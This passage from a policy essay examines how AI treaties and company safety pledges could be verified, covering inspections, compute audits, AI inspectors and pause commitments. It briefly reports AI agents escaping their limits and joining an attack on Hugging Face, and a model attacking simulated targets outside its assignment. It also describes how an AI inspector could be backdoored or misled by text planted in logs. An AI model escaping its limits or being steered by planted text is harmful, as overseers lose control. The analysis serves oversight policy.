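Under Article XI of the draft, China notifies the United States and sends the complaint to the director-general and the council. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If China is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the council to order a challenge inspection. If the council agrees, the United States must open the site within 24 hours.

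The draft assumes that one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. At that rate, 10,000 H100s reach the legal limit in 1.2 days.

| Step | Time since the complaint | Training by 10,000 chips | Training by 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States acknowledges | 36 hours | 1.3 times the limit | 13% of the limit |
| The United States explains | 5 days | 4.3 times the limit | 43% of the limit |
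| Inspectors enter, if the council approves at once | 6 days | 5.1 times the limit | 51% of the limit |

The larger site breaks the training limit before the first reply is due. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin of safety, which makes the breach less alarming. If the suspected run has two months left, 10,000 chips would take it to about fifty times the limit, and an inspection on the sixth day would come in time to stop nine-tenths of that work. China could also skip the exchange of letters and request an inspection on the first day under Article X.

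During the 24 hours before the inspectors enter, officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The article does not mention data cables, so the operator could still send out a half-finished model over them. Moving 10,000 chips would be much harder, and inspectors will recognise a data centre as soon as they are inside.

The council, not the inspectors, declares violations. It can then demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

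### The accused has a vote

The United States would have to consent to the inspection, the individual inspectors, and the ruling against itself. Article XI sets no deadline for the council, so after five days of strict time limits, a government with something to hide could delay indefinitely.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council objects.

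They gave the two governments this much control partly because no AI treaty can work without both the United States and China, and they think neither would accept limits it could not veto. A council of two can also change the rules faster than a large one. Above all, they expect each government to trust only its own analysis. The draft therefore has both run independent verification programmes and requires the technical body to give both everything it learns, unfiltered. In their view, the council does not need to be impartial, because each member already has the evidence and can decide for itself whether to stay in the treaty. Either government could invite more states to join, if the other agreed.

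The veto also protects an innocent government from a rival that wants to look around its military bases. In some parts of the draft, it leads to the more cautious outcome. A run between the two training limits needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so it does not start if they disagree. But if the two governments disagree about a challenge inspection, the suspected run continues.

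A small amendment could remove that difference by letting inspections go ahead unless both council members vote against them, which in practice would make inspections automatic. The draft already limits abuse by capping challenge inspections at twenty a year in each country. If the council grew, it could copy the three-quarters rule.

A neutral panel could then report only on how many chips are in the building. Three engineers from other countries, named years before any dispute, would be enough. They would not decide on penalties, so neither government would be trusting them with its security. But to reject their finding, the United States would have to contradict a count published by outsiders, which is more embarrassing than withholding consent in a private meeting. It would be difficult to find engineers whose governments depend on neither Washington nor Beijing, and the panel would still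 rely on the two rivals' intelligence services to tell it where to look. A panel with power to order sanctions is much less realistic, since either rival could ignore it, as India has ignored the court on the Indus.

### When the council cannot agree

Article XII lets any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The member may sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the site. Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", these actions are meant to be a last resort after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A hidden training run is nearly always time-sensitive, so this exception could cover most of the cases that matter.

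The attacker must publish, as soon as security permits, what it is targeting and what would make it stop. This gives the target the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council later reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. If China were the attacker, it could veto a finding that it had misused the article.

It is hard to imagine the United States accepting a Chinese strike on Midwestern soil as lawful and undeserving of reprisal. Scher and colleagues admit that no agreement can prevent a state from defending itself as it sees fit. They chose short deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting. The veto makes waiting less likely, because if the United States blocks the inspection, China must either take its word or consider an attack, even though a count of the chips might have shown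 that there was nothing to attack.

### What inspectors could find out now

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), verification has to answer whether the declared computers are doing what their owners claim and whether there are any undeclared ones. The smelter raises only the second question, which is easier to settle once inspectors are inside.

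| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | How many chips a country should have | Usable now, though smuggling leaves gaps |
| Satellite images and power data | Sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Usable now |
| Physical inspection | How many chips are in a building | Usable now, if the owner opens the door |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Usable now, with uncertain reliability |
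| Re-running declared work | What known chips computed | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Chips that report their location | Where a chip is, without a visit | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Network taps and sensors on chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs research and testing |

Sales records are useful because so few companies make the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If so, investigators looking for 10,000 missing chips would have to find them among a much larger number already missing from the records.

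Satellites and power data help less as sites get smaller. Ten thousand H100s draw about seven megawatts before cooling. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to pick out from above, and for a site with 100, the investigators depend mostly on purchase records and what people tell them.

The draft makes it easier for those people to come forward by voiding confidentiality agreements that would silence them and obliging member states to offer them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues like whistleblower schemes because they need no new technology, but caution that their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A government that can staff a secret site with a few trusted officers has less to fear from whistleblowers.

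*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes a more ambitious use of people. It would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, code and computing logs. The companies already keep most of these records, so the inspectors would not have to wait for new equipment. The plan is persuasive for companies that cooperate, but to find a project outside them, the inspectors would again have to count chips and study satellite pictures.

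Governments could start on some of this without agreeing to any limits. *The Closing Window (2026)* suggests that the United States and China exchange the locations of their major data centres and updates on what their unreleased systems can do. An investigator who already had a list of those locations would suspect the smelter much sooner.

### Working out what a chip has computed

A declared data centre is a harder case than the smelter. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, computation leaves no physical trace. Counting a data centre's chips shows only what they could have computed.

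*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one solution that resembles a financial audit. A data centre keeps a register of every job its chips perform. A checker re-runs a sample of the jobs to see whether the register is accurate, then works out whether the chips had enough time left over for an illegal run.

The audit has to be very accurate. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days, and on the draft's assumptions an illegal run needs about 280,000 of them, just under 4 per cent. If more time than that is unexplained, the operator cannot rule out a violation. Over a year, the limit on unexplained time falls to about a third of one per cent for 10,000 chips and a tenth of that for 100,000.

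The checker also needs somewhere to re-run the jobs. Neither side will send its code to a computer that the other could have tampered with, and Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between chips. Training uses many chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering customers' questions needs much less traffic between them. Inspectors could allow fast communication within groups of 128 chips and give each group only a slow link to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would require only small changes to existing equipment, but inspectors would have to be present to make sure nobody added a cable.

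Another idea is to attach to each chip a secure processor that would check the chip's work against agreed rules and block anything forbidden. Ammann, who helped develop this design, thinks it is technically feasible. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues expected a determined state could get round the chip-based ones until that research had made substantial progress.

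### Transparency and security

An inspector who reads a company's code to check for illegal training can also learn how to copy the company's methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure a rival can also endanger the state that provides it.

The draft deals with the problem by allowing lighter checks at sensitive sites, with fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. That may be the only way to get military data centres into a treaty, but it also means the weakest checks could apply where a government would be most likely to put a secret project.

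AI Frontiers argues that inspections would reveal little that rivals cannot already steal. Employees move between companies, discuss discoveries on internal message boards and sometimes publish them, and foreign intelligence services can bribe insiders or hack in. This is probably true of many commercial secrets. But a government may think it can still improve its defences against theft, and it would find it politically harder to let rivals inspect its sites than to tolerate some theft. Counting chips reveals far less than reading code, which is another reason to begin with undeclared sites.

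Better protection for secrets would also make a refusal more informative. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the smelter is hiding an illegal run, and that a guilty government would block an inspection 90 per cent of the time. If innocent governments block 30 per cent of inspections to protect unrelated secrets, a refusal raises China's estimate to 56 per cent. If a safer procedure means they block only 5 per cent, a refusal raises it to 89 per cent. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation when a government refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. That would be fair only if innocent governments could safely accept inspections.

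### An AI system as inspector

An inspector that could read everything but disclose almost nothing would ease this conflict. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might fill this role. It could, for example, examine a rival's models and records inside the rival's own facility and report only whether they met the agreed rules. The operator could then erase the system and whatever it had learned. Scher and Thiergart add that this depends on favourable developments in AI technology.

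AI Frontiers gives AI a smaller role. Inspectors would use a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its records for possible violations, and people would investigate what the agents found. Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommended AI inspectors in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

The main objection is that the companies best able to build the inspector are the ones it would inspect. A developer could train the system to overlook certain violations. Scher and colleagues explain that a model's inner workings are largely opaque even to experts, so the other side could examine the finished model and still miss this. Training the inspector jointly would help, but the two sides would have to share the kind of knowledge they are trying to protect.

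The accused would also control what the inspector reads. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick leading models into breaking their developers' rules, and that some models deceive their users. An operator could plant text in its logs to mislead an AI inspector, and could practise on a copy of the inspector first. An AI inspector also can't read the records of an undeclared data centre, so it would have been useless at the smelter.

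In all these proposals, AI systems establish facts and people decide what to do about them. An AI arbiter would be a larger step. Its one advantage over a human mediator is that it could carry out a threat to abandon talks every time, which a person may find hard to do when a deal is within reach. But a government that lost a ruling could blame a hidden flaw or tampering, and nobody could disprove the claim with current methods. Using AI to search logs on behalf of human inspectors is more promising, because the inspectors can check each suspicious entry themselves.

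### How much can change during an inquiry

Nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit by calculating how long a state would need to produce enough uranium for a weapon. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse observe that no such calculation exists for AI, because new abilities can appear with little warning.

A rough substitute is the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If this length doubles every four months and is one day's work when a complaint arrives, it would reach about two days' work by the end of an inquiry as long as the one into the Dogger Bank shooting, and eight days' work by the end of Bryan's year of cooling off.

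The doubling time is uncertain. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems, put it at 89 days since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), but at about 196 days since 2019. Later in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated it at close to four months. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which the leading systems have reached, so the recent pace is especially hard to judge.

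| Length of the procedure | Growth if task length doubles every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six days, as in the smelter case | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 45 days, from the clash to the League's report in 1925 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 128 days, from the shooting to the Dogger Bank report | 2.7 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| One year, as in Bryan's treaties | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |

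The uncertainty matters a great deal for a year-long procedure and hardly at all for one that lasts a week.

The ability to do longer tasks does not translate directly into military power, and a hidden project with a few thousand chips would probably improve more slowly than the whole industry. The accuser also worries more about the gap between the two sides than about the absolute level. If both keep developing AI at the same pace during an inquiry, the gap may not change much. But if a treaty halts development and only the accuser obeys it, all the progress in the table goes to the accused.

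In Gan's model, such a treaty becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. A leader and a follower, six months apart, both stop improving their AI systems but keep adding chips, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens nearly 19 months into the pause, when the leader's time to respond falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would mean the agreement wasn't worthwhile even at the start.

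These numbers are illustrative, but they help estimate the effect of a slow referee. At the rate Gan's figures decline, a leader that had to wait four months for a report before responding would have less than 6.9 months left after roughly the third month of the pause.

### What a standstill would have to stop

Halting work at the smelter would not be enough to stop the project, because the operator could resume training from a saved copy of the model in another building. A standstill therefore has to apply to the developer and all its computers.

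The draft treaty is a kind of permanent standstill. A government that discovers an illegal run must stop it, and the run can resume only if the technical body approves. But this rule has no effect if the government denies that there is a run. The draft does not provide for an interim order against a suspected site, like the one the Indus court issued over the concrete at Ratle. Such an order could require the owner to switch off the disputed machines when a complaint arrives and keep them off, under observation, until the inspectors report. An innocent owner would lose about a week's business, and the accuser could be required to pay for the loss if the complaint proved baseless.

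The developer's declared computers could keep serving customers. Inspectors would check them against the register, examine the logs of the largest jobs and slow the connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart propose. But those computers could also be helping to design the next model. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that existing models are not doing dangerous research. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors limit how long AI agents work without supervision and monitor how much computing power a company reserves for its own use. Both checks would require inspectors inside the company.

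Human researchers would also have to stop. Better methods have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a legal training run after a four-month inquiry could achieve what would have taken 1.4 times as much computation before it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* examines how governments could check limits on such research, but leaves open which research they should ban. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations and tracking where former AI researchers work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable, but a handful of people working on a new method with ordinary computers might escape notice. Such a group could not achieve much during a six-day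 inspection, but in a year-long cooling-off period it might find a method that makes the training limits obsolete.

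## Promises between AI companies

AI companies have promised to slow down, stop, or help a rival under certain conditions. In nearly every case, the company that made the promise also decides whether those conditions are met.

### OpenAI's offer to help a rival win

In 2018 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

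In July 1914 the Tsar promised only that his army would not attack while talks went on. OpenAI made a far larger concession in its Charter by promising to help a rival finish first. The promise applies only if the rival is close to AGI, is ahead of OpenAI, has the right values and takes safety seriously. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether the rival meets these conditions. If OpenAI's researchers put the rival's chance of success at 55 per cent and its executives put it at 45, the typical trigger, a better-than-even chance, would be met on one estimate but not the other. The rival could not appeal, and to prove how close it was, it would have to show a competitor its best unreleased work.

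In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, listing it alongside a cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* explains that the board decides how to weigh those interests. A non-profit foundation owns about a quarter of the stock. If the directors invoked the clause today, they would have to tell investors such as SoftBank, which put in $41 billion, that the company was about to help a competitor.

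OpenAI's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), does not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. It also has no numerical trigger. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the new principles guide its work, but the old Charter was still on its website that month. OpenAI seems never to have formally withdrawn the Charter's clause on stepping aside, though a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

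### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, made a promise that depended on its own models rather than on guesses about a rival's progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, and the company pledged to pause training if its models' abilities outran those safeguards. Anthropic still judged for itself whether it had to pause, but it could base that judgment on tests it ran itself.

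Anthropic dropped this pledge in a version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

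This argument is serious and follows from the same prisoner's dilemma that traps countries in an AI race, but it applied just as well in 2023. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing and hardly needs a pledge to make it do so. The pledge mattered when a rival was close behind, which is when the new condition removes it. The condition also raises the same difficulty as OpenAI's clause, because the size of Anthropic's lead depends on what its competitors have not yet released.

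Announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the pledge. Still, Anthropic faced no penalty for withdrawing, and other developers now have reason to expect that it would revise its next promise too. A pledge to pause if rivals also paused would answer Anthropic's objection, provided someone could tell each company whether the others had paused.

### Pacing the frontier

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI systems were writing most of the code at the major AI companies by the middle of 2026. Any promise to slow down by then came from companies already spending and training at full scale.

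Employees at AI companies can press for restraint, as in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, but they cannot commit their employers to it. On 12 September, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match the commitment and that Elon Musk had written "Dario is right".

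Embedded evaluators would improve on the usual arrangement, in which outsiders get a finished model for a short time before its release. They could see what a company trains and whether it has stopped when it claims to have paused, which is one of the four tests of a late promise. But agreeing to admit evaluators does not commit a company to follow their instructions.

Altman described another check in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work will be safe enough, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. The safety case rightly comes before the run, but OpenAI both writes it and decides whether it is good enough. Altman also said that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", although he accepted that progress would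 be slower than it could have been.

OpenAI made another conditional promise that autumn, about AI systems that improve themselves without human direction. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must depend on human control and informed democratic choices. OpenAI also proposed international standards for what counts as good evidence of safety, which any referee would need.

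OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On 30 November OpenAI suggested a way to make such limits measurable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI proposed comparing models using perplexity alongside other tests.

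Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. An evaluator could calculate it quickly on a text the company had never seen, which leaves less room for argument than asking whether a project is "close to AGI". But companies divide text into pieces differently, so the evaluator would have to convert the figures before comparing them. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. If the threshold depended on perplexity alone, a company could build a far more dangerous system without reaching it.

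### The White House accord

The most prominent joint promise is a one-page document that Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. The document calls on each company to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

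Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, the accord sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether the public will see the results. It also does not specify what the board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. A company could therefore comply fully with the accord while continuing a training run that its auditor thought was unsafe.

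The document's verbs are also weak. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" have the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, writes that any government lawyer would strike out this wording because nobody could ever show that a signatory had broken it. The companies use "will" only when promising to meet regularly about standards.

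Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though with questions still open. The accord establishes that an outsider should check a company's controls, and it says that Congress might later turn the commitments into law. But it gives signatories no way to complain if they suspect a rival of cheating.

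After nine weeks, the signatories met the government's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to a timetable, which appears in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for monitoring whether models enter systems they should not | 31 December 2026 |
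| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 (an aim) |

At the start of December, the main result of the accord was a schedule. The deadlines are useful because outsiders can easily tell whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, although it is harder for them to judge whether the auditor is any good.

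The task force is also a doubtful supervisor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Trump gave it the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in superintelligence, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech news report. That job gives Clayton a reason to hesitate before telling the leading American company to stop. The government also met the largest AI companies in August to clear up confusion over the regulation of frontier models, but kept the rulebook private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), so a company that has not seen the rules cannot judge whether a rival is following them.

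### Could a rival check a pause?

OpenAI has paused some of its work, which makes its promises more believable than words alone would. In August 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, and in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind.

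These pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's own agents had escaped their limits, including July's attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons of its own to stop, so the pauses are weaker evidence that it would stop because a rival or a referee asked. The August pause also lasted only two weeks. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, a competitor that kept working would have improved by about 8 per cent in that time.

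A competitor would have struggled to confirm that either pause took place. Electricity readings would have been weak evidence, because OpenAI's data centres were still serving customers. A competitor could see that a product was delayed, but the reason might be that it wasn't good enough to sell. Employees might talk, but they may know only about their own team. The company also decides which models count as its "most capable models", so it could continue with slightly smaller ones.

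An embedded evaluator could do much better by reading the company's computing records and telling rivals only whether any large run had continued. To make these records harder to falsify later, the company could send the evaluator a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its log, a short code that changes if anybody alters the log. The log could stay private unless another company complained. The evaluator would still need an audit like the one Scher and Thiergart describe, because the fingerprint cannot show that the company wrote the log honestly.

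### Who could referee

METR, which produced the task-length estimates used earlier, is a non-profit that tests AI models. It relies on donations and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. Its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack shows how much an outsider can find out with good access. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. But METR depends on companies for access, and a company that disliked its conclusions could refuse access next time.

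Government institutes have more money and can handle classified information. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results from tests on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. The institute published the results more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. The institute's American counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so a Chinese company would hardly consider it neutral.

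California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives some promises legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could still have weakened its pledge to pause, but secretly ignoring the pledge would have been illegal.

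| Possible referee | Access | Funding | Independence | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | What the company agrees to show | Donations | Needs companies' goodwill for access | None |
| Government security institutes | Models, by agreement with the company | Taxpayers | Free of the companies, but not of their own government | None of their own |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Whatever the contract allows | The company it audits | The company can choose and replace it | None; it reports to the board |
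| California's attorney general | Published frameworks, and evidence gathered for a case | Taxpayers | Free of the companies | Can seek penalties after a violation |

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic backed SB 53 and similar transparency bills in New York and Illinois, but Amodei no longer thinks they are enough. In his June essay, he called for mandatory third-party tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

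Such an agency would fix the biggest weakness in the table. But it would need authority over training as well as release to deal with a secret training run, and it could not inspect a developer in another country. Some scientists want an international body for AI, which would be more neutral between American and Chinese companies than any national agency. Its access and powers would depend on what both governments would accept, however, and the draft treaty's double veto suggests they might accept little.

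The most practical arrangement for disputes among American companies may be for METR or a similar group to establish the facts from inside the companies, and for an agency with legal authority to act on its reports. A common fund could pay the group, so that no company could punish it by cancelling a contract. The companies could set up the fact-finding now, without any new law.

### The antitrust problem

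American antitrust law complicates any agreement between rivals to slow down. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to produce less. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, a customer could argue that this was an agreement to produce less.

A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule that kept engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that judges could not make an exception on the ground that competition was dangerous. AI companies would be making a very similar argument, though they could point out that their agreement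 covered safety measures, not prices.

Altman has said that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start giving the public more confidence. This is true of embedded evaluators and safety cases, which a company can adopt without consulting its rivals. Shared methods for testing models also carry fairly little legal risk. Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of progress carries much more, as does OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a rival, since under the Charter the two companies would settle the terms by agreement. Trump's signature on the accord does not protect the companies, because a president's approval cannot exempt them from a statute.

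Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, or Congress could grant an exemption. It would be simpler for Congress to make the safety thresholds compulsory, because each company would then be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with its competitors.

A neutral evaluator could lower the antitrust risk of promises between AI companies. If each company gave its training plans only to the evaluator, rivals would not learn one another's schedules, which they might otherwise use to coordinate prices or product launches. But if the evaluator told all the companies when to slow down, and they had agreed to obey, a court might find that they had made an illegal agreement through it.

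### When a safety agreement holds

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models when racing developers would take precautions without any agreement. In the model, a careless developer works faster than a careful one but risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 at the careful pace, and careless work is 1.5 times as fast. Reaching the prize sooner makes it worth 150, before allowing for the risk of disaster. Two developers that work at the same speed share the prize equally on average, and a careful developer that races a careless one gets nothing. Leaving out the small profits that developers make along the way, the expected gains are:

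| Risk of disaster from carelessness | Each, if both are careful | A careless developer against a careful one | Each, if both are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 15 |

The developers in the model tend to copy whichever approach has earned more. At a 20 per cent risk they become careless and are better off for it. At 80 per cent they usually end up careful without any help. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they tend to end up careless although both would gain from being careful. The limits of this range are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed advantage.

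Whether an agreement needs a penalty depends on where the risk falls in this range. At a 50 per cent risk, a developer that promises to be careful gains 25 by breaking its word, so if a referee catches half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 50. At a 70 per cent risk, a developer that is sure its rival will be careful gets 50 by being careful too and only 45 by cheating. It then needs only good evidence that its rival is keeping the agreement, which an embedded evaluator could provide even without the power to stop a run.

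The same group examined agreements directly in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). Developers choose before the race whether to sign a safety agreement, and only those who sign and then break it face a penalty. This arrangement led to good outcomes across the range of risks they studied, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalty. Punishing every developer that moved fast did worse when the risk was low, because it held back work worth doing.

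In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's gains and harms no one else. If it also harmed the public, precautions would be worth taking at risks well below 33 per cent, but developers would still have no reason of their own to take them. Companies also disagree about how large the risk is. A company that puts it at 20 per cent would see no point in signing, while one that puts it at 70 per cent would be eager to sign. Common tests could narrow that disagreement before companies negotiate a penalty.

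Current penalties are far too small for the harder cases. Desmarais reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was worth $800 billion. If winning the race were worth even a tenth of that, the 25 units a cheater gains in the example would be worth $20 billion, and a referee that caught half of all violations would need a penalty of more than $40 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the White House accord has no fine.
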